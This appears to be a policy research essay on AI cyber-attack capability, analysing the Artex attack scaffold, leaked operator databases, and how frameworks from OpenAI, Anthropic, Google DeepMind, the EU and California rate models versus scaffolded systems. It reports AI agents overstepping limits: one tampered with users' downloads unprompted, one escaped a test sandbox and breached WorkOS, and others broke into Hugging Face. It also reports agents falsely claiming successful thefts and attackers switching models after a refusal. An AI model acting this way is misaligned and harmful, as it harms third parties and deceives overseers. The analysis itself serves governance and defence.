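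Neither figure is a count of attackers. UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online* reports that Silas Cutler, who ran the Censys scan, said some of the installations may belong to authorised testers. Only 155 of the hosts Censys found also ran another tool that the company classes as a threat. The figures could also miss some attackers, because neither scan could detect installations on private networks.

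### Inside ten operators' databases

Ten of the installations Check Point found were so badly configured that their entire databases were open. The databases held the operators' instructions, their choice of models and the agents' steps. These records are unusually good evidence because they include failed attacks and show what the human contributed. IT-Online and a Polish news report on the study, Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026), together give details of three campaigns.

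| What the operator wanted | Targets | Duration | What the agents obtained | What was usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | 10 unofficial app services | About two weeks | More than 300 certificates and their passwords | 3 certificates |
| Login data for mobile-game accounts | 13 account-trading sites | About 5 days | More than 190,000 sets of login data | About 6,000, estimated from a sample |
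| Cryptocurrency | 292 objectives | 4 days | 230 security findings, some with database access | $0 |

In the certificate campaign, the operator mostly asked how things were going and which target was closest to being compromised. The agents found the weaknesses, searched the compromised systems for certificates, and checked which were still valid. This is about as close to a full end-to-end operation as any publicly documented case. But the operator had chosen the goal and the targets, which were grey-market businesses that may not have had much security.

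The cryptocurrency campaign generated 400,791 agent messages, and Check Point stresses that the operator gave no further prompts after setting the initial goals. Spider's Web, however, reports that when the first attempts made no money, the operator allowed the system to look for new victims on its own. The operator still supervised the system very little, but did notice the failure and change the plan.

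The agents in this campaign were technically capable enough to exploit serious flaws. One found credentials for the storage behind a cryptocurrency service's apps, worked out that it could tamper with what users downloaded, and did so without being told to. Somebody later restored the original file, and Check Point found no sign that the operator profited.

Other agents reported successful thefts because a server had replied "success", although the attacker's wallet was still empty. ARTEMIS made a similar mistake when it took a server's "OK" for a successful login. A scaffold could catch the false theft reports with an ordinary program that checks the wallet balance. The certificate campaign had a check of this kind, so the operator knew that only three of the 300 certificates were usable.

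The certificate campaign also used far more tokens than the cryptocurrency campaign, about 36 billion (3.6 billion per target) compared with 167.5 million (less than 600,000 per objective). The Last Ones was never completed with fewer than 30 million tokens. Some of the cryptocurrency campaign's failure may therefore come from having too few tokens per objective, although more tokens would not have corrected the false reports of theft.

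Check Point estimates that the 36 billion tokens cost between $700 and $1,500 at DeepSeek's official prices. That is two to four cents per million tokens, compared with about $2.30 per million for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. The two counts may treat repeated text differently, but an ordinary criminal could evidently afford far more tokens than AISI has ever used on a range.

Models from the DeepSeek Flash family appeared most often in the ten databases, and three installations had American models configured. Check Point saw safeguards interfere only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5. That operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. Because Artex works with many models, when one refused, the attacker lost only the difference in capability between it and the next best.

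### Other attacks with Artex

CrowdStrike says that a China-linked group it calls VAPOR PANDA used Artex against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a human steering the agents at key decision points. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the initial break-in at nine of the targets, or about 4%. The operator may have supplied judgement that the agents lacked, but the reports don't show how much each contributed.

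The scaffold's contribution is easiest to see in the speed of attacks. Help Net Security reports a case from Microsoft in which an agent went from searching public code for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports another attack in which login attempts peaked at 2,900 a minute. An ordinary password-guessing program can also work at that rate, but it can't then decide what to do with the accounts it opens.

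In November the software company WorkOS confirmed that a researcher's Artex agent had escaped from an isolated test environment, broken into one of WorkOS's internal sales applications and obtained customer data. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. Nobody had picked either company as a victim, so the break-ins can't be explained by people choosing easy targets. WorkOS did acknowledge security failings, including slow detection.

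### What case reports leave out

A case report describes one combination of attacker, model, scaffold and victim, with no comparison group. Nobody knows what the certificate thief would have obtained with Claude Code instead of Artex, with a stronger model, or with older automated tools. In the South Korean case, the attacker ran Artex mainly with a DeepSeek model but also used Claude Code and Grok, so researchers could not tell how much Artex itself added even if they had a complete log.

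Investigators also see a skewed sample of attackers. Check Point's ten databases came from operators who had left them open, and they make up less than 1% of the live installations it counted. CrowdStrike and AWS likewise got much of their information from files that attackers had left publicly accessible. Attackers who make that mistake are probably less skilled than average in other ways too. Careful attackers may therefore achieve more with the same tools than these cases suggest, and operators may leave everything to the agents less often.

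Most reports start from a victim who noticed a break-in, so they leave out nearly all failed attacks. If nine organisations report intrusions, the attacker's success rate could be 4% or 90%, depending on how many others the attacker tried. The databases that Check Point obtained are valuable because they record failed attempts too. Their totals are still not a reliable count of successes, because the 400,791 messages measure only activity, and some of the 230 findings may be false, since the agents sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened.

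The firms that publish these reports have a commercial interest in the subject. Check Point and CrowdStrike sell protection against such attacks, and AWS ends its account with advice that includes its own security products. Anthropic, which in 2025 disclosed an espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002, made the model the attackers used. These interests don't make the reports false, and some of the findings count against the idea of a powerful AI attacker. Check Point published the campaign that earned nothing, and AWS stressed its attacker's limited skill. But the firms choose which cases to publish and which numbers to put first, and outsiders can rarely check the underlying logs.

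### Where field and range results agree

Success on a cyber range means reaching an objective that the testers know has value, but what an attacker steals from real systems may be worthless. 99% of the stolen certificates failed validation, and about 97% of the game logins no longer worked. An agent on a live network also has to deal with thousands of irrelevant machines, visual interfaces designed for people, and misleading replies.

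Real attackers can also choose their victims. An agent that breaks into 4% of networks would fail all ten attempts on a range about two-thirds of the time, but if it attacked 200 organisations, it would breach eight on average. Range scores are therefore a better guide to the danger to one particular network than to the total harm from attackers who will accept any victim.

Both kinds of evidence show that known techniques are enough to cause serious harm where defences are weak. Models completed The Last Ones by combining known techniques, and the FortiGate and Artex attackers relied mainly on weak passwords and other basic faults. Both also show that agents generate a lot of detectable activity, as they did in AgentCyberRange. Google's threat researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, find that attackers using tools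 like Artex sacrifice stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. Google expects that to change, and expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report.

Test results and field cases differ most on hardened targets. The Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, with no security team watching, while the FortiGate attacker gave up on well-protected networks. The attackers' weaker models explain at least part of this difference. The FortiGate campaign ended more than six months before GPT-6 Astra came out, and the Artex operators mostly used cheap models. So the field cases are poor evidence that hardened networks are safe from the strongest models.

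Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing an attacker's scaffold in the laboratory. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of decoys for AI attackers, runs an unmodified copy of Artex with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on closed networks, against 60 known flaws in web applications. Running the same model against the same targets in a minimal loop would measure how much Artex adds to the model's performance, at least for the initial break-in.

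## Documents: what laws and company thresholds take as the unit

A law or company policy could assess any of the four systems described at the start: the bare model, the product as shipped, the best scaffolded system available, or the best one foreseeable. Most of the texts in force name the model, but their testing rules often include scaffolding. A threshold that appears to assess a model alone may therefore assess a model with tools, sub-agents and a large token budget.

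Four questions help identify what a law or company threshold assesses: what the grammatical subject of the threshold is, whether testers must use scaffolds and tools, whose resources set the standard of effort, and whether a new scaffold reopens the assessment.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating end-to-end attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and the framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified the standard those safeguards must meet.

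A model reaches Critical by meeting either of two conditions:

- The exploit condition: a "tool-augmented model" can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and write working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- The attack condition: the model can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when a person gives it only a high-level goal.

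In both conditions, "model" means a model with tools. Only the exploit condition uses the phrase "tool-augmented", but the attack condition must also assume tools, because a model without them couldn't attack anything. OpenAI has since dropped the phrase when restating the conditions, though it still describes a Critical model as one that could do these things "with the right tools and access".

Under OpenAI's more explicit testing rules, tests should approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. Testers should use the highest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, testers should also consider fine-tuning it, since an attacker could. Testing this way comes close to rating the best available scaffolded system.

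OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe only how well defended the target is, not who the attacker is. By contrast, its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons refers to novices with basic technical training, and one of the Critical conditions refers to experts. A tester applying the cyber thresholds therefore has to decide whether to spend as much as a lone criminal would or as much as an intelligence service would, and that choice could determine whether a model is rated High or Critical.

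OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound, and it undertakes to monitor new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". The framework also covers several kinds of new deployment:

- an agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major features
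- an incremental update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

Under these rules, a major new scaffold would probably trigger a new assessment if it came from OpenAI, but probably not if it came from someone else, because OpenAI would not have deployed anything. When someone outside OpenAI published Artex, for example, OpenAI's only relevant commitment was to monitor and reassess, which has no deadline.

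### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic often revises its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It lists four new versions between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

Under version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic set thresholds for models but had to consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. It also had to reassess a model once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. This rule allowed for the possibility that a model can become more dangerous without changing. But Anthropic counted the six months by the calendar, so one unusually good scaffold would not have brought the next assessment forward. Version 2.0 also had no formal cyber threshold; Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability it was still investigating.

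Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Version 3.4 puts more weight on Risk Reports and includes a procedure for outside experts to review them. External review could matter particularly for scaffolds, because an outsider has more reason than the developer to object that a test used a weak scaffold.

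Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, also sets capability levels for "frontier AI models". The company described the first version, from 2024, as addressing risks "at the model level". Version 2.0, from February 2025, added that testers would try to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding, so that the tests also covered systems people were likely to build with the model. Unlike OpenAI's standard, this one covers likely future systems as well as existing scaffolds.

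"Appropriate" leaves a lot to the company's judgement, though. A commentary on the latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Nobody outside the company is well placed to notice if testers choose a poor scaffold.

In its first Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta started from outcomes, such as the automated end-to-end compromise of a company network protected according to best practice. It then asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring about such an outcome. OpenAI credits the framework as a partial influence on its own criteria for choosing risks. Meta's definition applies whether the crucial skill sits in the model or the scaffold, but testers still have to choose a scaffold.

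### The European Union

The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose AI by model. A model falls into the strictest category, "systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also decide to put a model in this category, based on the criteria in Annex XIII.

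The presumption does not depend on scaffolds. Writing a planner or adding sub-agents involves no training, and a larger token budget adds computation only when someone runs the model. An agent could go from failing every attempt on a cyber range to succeeding every time without its model coming any closer to the 10^25 threshold. Annex XIII has broader criteria, including parameters, training data, number of users, and test results that take account of the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The Commission could therefore consider an agent's performance with tools when it decides whether to designate the model.

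The Act doesn't specify which scaffold to test with, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses this. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter treats cyber offence as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, and its elicitation rules are more demanding than most company policies.

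Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include adjusting the scaffold, the tools and the computation per attempt. Their elicitation must at least match what the misuse actors in the risk scenario could do. It must also match how signatories expect people to use the model, taking into account systems already built around similar models if signatories know about them and can't rule out a similar use of their own model.

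This last provision comes closest to covering a scaffold like Artex. A signatory releasing a model similar to those Artex operators already use would find it hard to rule out the same use of its own model. The Code doesn't require testers to predict scaffolds unlike any in use.

The Code also has the clearest retesting rule. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their case for its safety. The Code's examples include access to additional tools, more computation per attempt, and changes in how people integrate the model into larger systems. A new scaffold would qualify only if its effect were material, but an outside scaffold that doubled a model's success rate on hardened networks surely would.

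### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcome. The definition includes a cyberattack that a frontier model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the attack contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

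OpenAI's framework sets a higher threshold than California law, defining "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that did $5 billion of damage would be a catastrophe under California law but fall far below OpenAI's threshold. California's cyberattack clause also requires that no human meaningfully oversee the attack. In the VAPOR PANDA campaign, a person steered the Artex agents at key points, so a more destructive campaign of the same kind might not count under that clause.

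SB 53 leaves capability thresholds to developers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds, and must follow it. The law also lets them choose the tools, scaffolds and token budget. They must report on a new model, or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and their frameworks must explain how they decide what counts as substantial. A scaffold normally leaves the model unchanged, so a developer could reasonably conclude that a new scaffold doesn't require a new report.

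New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's approach, and it too relies heavily on the framework each developer writes.

Company definitions thus acquire legal force. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By changing what it means by "best presently-available scaffolds", OpenAI could change how it meets its legal duties without a vote by legislators.

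### The texts side by side

The following table answers the four questions for the texts that address them most directly.

| Text | What it rates | Tools and scaffolds in tests | Standard of effort | Does a new scaffold reopen the assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | A model, "tool-augmented" in one condition | Best available | The adversary in OpenAI's threat model | Yes for OpenAI's own major agents; at its discretion for others |
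| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | A model | Gains from scaffolding considered | A realistic attacker | Only through the six-month rule |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (2025) | A model | "Appropriate" scaffolding | Systems people will probably build | No specific rule |
| EU AI Act | A model, mainly by training computation | Available tools are one criterion | None set | Not automatically |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk from a model | State of the art | Relevant misuse actors and expected use | Yes, if the change is material |
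| California SB 53 | A model by training computation, a risk by outcome | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Only if the developer counts it as a substantial modification |

The texts are more similar in what they rate than in how companies should test it. A company could truthfully report under one text that a model is below the threshold after a single run with a simple loop, but relying on that run alone would breach another text's elicitation rules.

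The standard of effort is the hardest to apply because "a realistic attacker" could mean almost anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies write detailed threat scenarios specifying the attacker, the flaws, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. Testers can then match their tests to a specific scenario. These scenarios would be more useful if they also specified a token budget and a scaffold, since two testers could agree on the attacker and still give the model very different amounts of help.

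### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It immediately tightened security and paused internal work that didn't meet the new controls. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold.

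OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company published two days later, contains the evidence. Company experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, the core of the software that runs a computer. They gave it a goal, the source code, working builds and standard research tools such as debuggers. They supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

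Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Within 12 hours of work on the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

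For these tests, OpenAI ran Astra in its standard Codex scaffold at the highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents. This setup went far beyond a minimal loop, but Codex is a general coding product, not a scaffold built for hacking. The cyber results compare Astra with other models, not with Astra in other scaffolds, so they don't show that Codex was the best scaffold available, as the framework requires.

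That gap doesn't weaken the Critical rating, because a better scaffold could only have raised Astra's results. The choice of scaffold matters much more when a company rates a model below a threshold. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and a poor scaffold could have hidden a Critical capability.

The rest of OpenAI's evidence came from automated tests. OpenAI had retired its own CTF suite because models had become too good at it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the 41 browser-engine tasks on which testers had also tried Kimi K3. OpenAI gives full credit for a task if the model runs code of its choice in any of five attempts, so this score reflects an attacker who can retry.

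The perfect score may also reflect memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious flaws published after Astra's training data ended. On these, Astra ran code of its choice far more often than Sol did, and it also found two flaws that nobody had reported. On another new test, where models had to break out of software similar to OpenAI's own internal systems, Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges and Sol solved one.

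OpenAI doesn't specify which of the two conditions Astra met. Its plain-language summary, about finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, closely matches the exploit condition, and most of the evidence also concerns that condition. OpenAI still had to use some judgement in applying "many", because the expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. The framework lets OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such decisions, weigh all the available evidence instead of applying a fixed score.

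The published evidence for the attack condition was weaker in September than in December, when AISI reported that Astra had succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, although that network had no defenders.

### One model, two readings

Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI before the release and reached a more cautious conclusion about hardened targets. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34.

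| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In these tests, Astra exploited the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox. An attacker would have needed another flaw to take over an ordinary installation.

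Both of OpenAI's Critical conditions require success against hardened systems. A regulator who had only Irregular's results could reasonably have rated Astra High, while one who had only OpenAI's expert tests could have rated it Critical, even though both sets of results came from the same model and the same evaluation programme. The disagreement is hypothetical, because Irregular assigns no levels and OpenAI included Irregular's findings in the system card.

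Several differences could explain this. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra the web, dozens of sub-agents and, for the browser, 41 hours in total. The Elite challenges may also have been harder than the browser in OpenAI's test. If the challenges were equally difficult, seven failures would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 35%. To find out how much the scaffold mattered, someone would have to run Astra on the Elite challenges in OpenAI's set-up.

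The framework doesn't list the protections a system needs to count as "hardened", so whatever the scaffold, two careful testers can disagree about whether the target qualifies, as well as about the agent. OpenAI's own experts realised only after Astra's first success that their browser build lacked some of its normal protections.

Irregular's results on longer operations supported a high rating more strongly. Astra completed 9 of Irregular's 10 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for Sol. Someone rating the model by what an attacker could achieve with retries would give more weight to the nine completed scenarios than to the 59%, which would matter more if the rating required reliable performance.

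### Retesting in practice

OpenAI has sometimes reassessed a variant of a model it had already rated. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that the company evaluated GPT-5.6-Cyber before launch, although it had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol. It kept the rating at High. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI rated the successor, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical in November.

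GPT-5.6-Cyber is rated High, even though OpenAI's researchers used it to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that could be chained to escape the browser's sandbox. It may have stayed at High because people directed the work, whereas the exploit condition for Critical requires a model to succeed without human intervention. If so, a model that makes an expert very dangerous could remain below Critical, even though an expert attacker would have no reason to work without the model.

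These variants were new models. OpenAI has been less consistent about new products built on an existing model. When it released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the o3 system card, saying that both used the same underlying model. In September 2026, it added an appendix to the Astra card for dots, a set of always-on agents powered by Astra. The appendix shows that OpenAI considered the agents worth documenting separately, but not that it ran another full round of cyber tests.

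OpenAI is also changing its framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it promised a revision that would better reflect future models and the environments in which they operate. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra using the same two conditions.

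OpenAI gives its formal rating to a model, but its new monitoring rules also depend on whether the model is used with tools. For models at least as capable as Sol, the company monitors all training and evaluation that involves tools. For Astra, it extended this to every internal use with tools, and it later added similar monitoring to customers' use. It estimates that its internal monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

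## Should the definition apply to the model or to the scaffolded system?

OpenAI's split between rating the model and monitoring its use with tools reflects a wider disagreement about which of the two matters. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that most safety questions can't be answered without knowing how and where people will use the model. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for either side don't help.

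Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with misuse. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email, and that the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees. A network scan likewise looks the same whether or not the network's owner has agreed to it. This is a good argument against relying on a model's refusals, but a weaker one against rating a model's skill, because models differ in skill whatever the user intends. In the APT-Agent tests, GPT-4o succeeded 84% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo never achieved an exploit in the same scaffold.

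### Rating the bare model

A tester can run every new model with the same loop, tools, token budget and network, and another tester can repeat the work. AISI relies on this to track progress. The EU AI Act also applies to the model, though mainly through its training computation.

Rating the bare model also makes it clear who is responsible. The developer trained the model, decides whether to release its weights and can add safeguards, while nobody controls all the scaffolds that strangers might write. Narayanan and Kapoor think people keep treating safety as a model property because it is convenient. If safety were a model property, a company could check a model before release and would be liable only if its guarantee failed.

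The main objection to rating the model alone is that the rating leaves out what other people can add to it. With a plain shell and an expert's prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 captured something valuable in 3 of the 40 test networks that Singer and colleagues built. With Incalmo, a scaffold that anyone could download, it did so in 37. A rating based on the plain-shell result would have been accurate for the bare model, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge what an attacker could do.

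Even the ranking of models may change with the scaffold, because a minimal loop can suit one model better than another. When Wang and colleagues swapped components, the system using Sonnet 4.5 went from the best they had tested to one that never confirmed an exploitable flaw.

Happe and Cito expect models to need less scaffolding as they improve, which would bring the bare model's score closer to what an attacker can achieve. But that score would rise only after attackers with good scaffolds already had the capability, so although it would be a useful measure of progress, it would give poor early warning.

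### Rating the product as shipped

Most people use a model through its developer's product, with safeguards that capability tests usually switch off. The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the extreme example of an application that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The application can't do much damage, however capable the model inside it is.

Real safeguards are less complete, but they still matter. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of attempts to get around Astra's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher-risk. AISI researchers quoted by Mathur list safeguards and monitoring among the barriers between success on Zero Energy and a real attack. If a rating ignores these measures, developers get no credit for building them.

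A refusal rate can be misleading, however, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI might close the account before an attempt succeeds, so the strength of the safeguards depends on its monitoring as well as on the model.

It is also unclear what counts as the product. A chat application comes with its developer's own scaffold, but customers can connect almost any scaffold to a programming interface. Singer and colleagues ran ten models from three companies inside the Incalmo scaffold, and Google's free allowance covered all their use of Gemini 2 Flash. If the product includes the interface, testing it means testing it with other people's scaffolds.

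Product ratings make the least sense for open-weight models, because users can discard the developer's scaffold and may be able to train away the model's refusals. Haigh of the NCSC, quoted by Help Net Security, expects open models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027, based on how far they currently lag. But AISI says its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, safeguards on the closed products will only delay attackers.

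Finally, a model can cause harm before it is a product. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues that many proposed AI policies fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. A product rating can help a company decide whom to sell access to, but it comes too late to govern training and testing.

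### Rating the best available system

The case for rating the best available system is that attackers aren't restricted to the scaffold a developer ships, so the rating should measure what they could assemble. The consulting firm Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that people should increasingly judge cyber risk by the whole system, meaning a model together with its harness, tools and autonomy.

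Booz Allen had nine American and nine Chinese models attack an enterprise network. Half of each model's score measured how well it found flaws in programs without seeing the source code. The other half measured how far it got through seven stages of an intrusion, with and without login credentials. Booz Allen judged this progress from the network's logs, not the model's own claims. Claude Mythos scored 74 on the first half and 86 on the second, averaging 80, and was the only model to complete the full intrusion unaided.

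The firm then gave the 15th-ranked model an attack harness, and the model matched the leader, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Sonnet, which had scored only 13 without the harness. If the result holds up, a buyer or regulator who relied on the original ranking would have badly underestimated Sonnet. Neither article gives success rates, so the size of the gain is unclear. It is also unclear whether Mythos would have improved with the same harness.

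Booz Allen has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells protection against scaffolded attackers. Booz Allen (2026) announced the report together with Guile, a product that uses decoys and false leads to divert AI attackers. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports that the company's defensive measures cut autonomous attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. This commercial interest is a reason to repeat the harness test independently, although Singer and colleagues found a similarly large effect with a different scaffold.

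Booz Allen also continues to rank models, and its *Cyber Weapon Index* has grown to include 30 of them, tested under identical conditions. The firm evidently still finds model scores useful for comparison, even though it thinks they understate the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no product to sell, hold a similar view of testing. They want testers to find out what the latest AI lets attackers do, so that defenders get early warning, and they accept that this may require better hacking pipelines. They think a developer might avoid building one because, if it worked, the company would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model people could use for attacks and had no way to prevent this. They therefore want outside groups to lead the testing.

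If the definition applies to the scaffolded system, a model's rating can change after its release. A developer could release a model that passes in March and fails in September because a stranger has published a better planner. That seems unfair to the developer, but the danger to potential victims has increased. Dating each rating would make clear that the danger had changed even though the model had not.

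The result also depends on how well the tester chooses a scaffold. Incalmo did very well on Singer and colleagues' networks but found nothing on the university network where ARTEMIS came second. Testing several scaffolds reduces this dependence but can't remove it.

Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, gives a practical reason why many criminals may never bother with the best scaffold. They want easy money and won't do extra work unless forced to, and they still make plenty from old flaws. But this argument applies better to scaffolds that attackers must build than to ones they can download, such as Artex, which spread within weeks. Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can do the whole job.

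The remaining objection is that expertise somebody else wrote into the scaffold may be wrongly attributed to the model. Incalmo's programs choose exploits, move stolen data and keep track of every captured machine. If they carry out nearly all of the attack, restricting the model inside the scaffold could be pointless.

### Allowing for later scaffolds

A rating of today's best system can go out of date while people are still using the model. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework partly allows for this by having testers consider systems that people are likely to build. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a six-month limit on accumulated improvements. A more general approach would be to add a safety margin to the measured result.

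The evidence for some margin is strong. According to Engadget, AISI stresses that its Zero Energy results show only the models' minimum capabilities. On its earlier ranges, AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the token limit. It is much harder to say how large the margin should be.

The margin has to cover the step from today's best scaffold to the next one. It doesn't have to cover the difference between a minimal loop and a good scaffold, because a test of the best available system already includes that. For example, with GPT-5.2, PentestGPT v2 solved 85% of the XBOW exercises, 24 percentage points more than the 61% solved by the best of the four older purpose-built agents. One step on one set of web exercises is very little evidence to base a law on, and the next step could be much smaller or larger.

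The right margin also depends on whether the developer can restrict access later. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the limit is a 50% success rate and a model reaches 30% with the best scaffold. If the company hosts the model and retests it every few months, a 10-point margin might be enough, because the company can restrict access if the score rises. If it publishes the weights, it can't take them back, so a larger margin makes sense. A 30-point margin would put the same model over the limit, at 60%.

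Critics could fairly object that a developer might be blocked from releasing a model because of a scaffold nobody ever builds, and would have no experiment to contest the forecast with. Testing under generous conditions is easier to defend than adding a margin to the test result. Testers could supply more tokens, hints about the route or an expert to steer the agent, which AISI suggests might improve results. If a model fails alone but succeeds with modest help, a better scaffold could plausibly replace some of that help. If it fails even with that help, a smaller margin is reasonable.

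### Scaffold gain and model contribution

To decide whether a model deserves the blame, it helps to measure two differences.

**Scaffold gain** is a model's success rate with the scaffold minus its success rate with a minimal scaffold. For Sonnet 4 on Singer and colleagues' networks, this is 37/40 − 3/40, or 85 percentage points.

**Model contribution** is the success rate with the model minus the success rate with the best non-AI planner in the same scaffold. A non-AI planner could be a program with fixed rules for choosing the next machine to scan or attack.

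The scaffold gain depends on what counts as success. Singer and colleagues count a network as a success if the agent obtained at least one valuable asset in at least one of five trials. Incalmo did this in all five trials on 28 networks and the plain shell on none, so requiring success in every trial reduces the gain to 0.70. Requiring the agent to obtain every valuable asset across its five trials reduces the gain to 0.23, because Incalmo did so on only 9 networks and the shell again on none.

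Scaffold gain alone can't show whether the model matters. Suppose a model and scaffold together succeed on 90% of networks. The same result could come about in four very different ways:

| Model in a minimal loop | Ordinary program in the scaffold | Scaffold gain | Model contribution | What restricting the model would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 85 points | 5 points | Very little, because the scaffold holds most of the expertise |
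| 5% | 5% | 85 points | 85 points | Prevent most attacks, because they need both parts |
| 85% | 5% | 5 points | 85 points | Prevent most attacks, because the scaffold adds little |
| 85% | 85% | 5 points | 5 points | Very little, because the program can replace the model |

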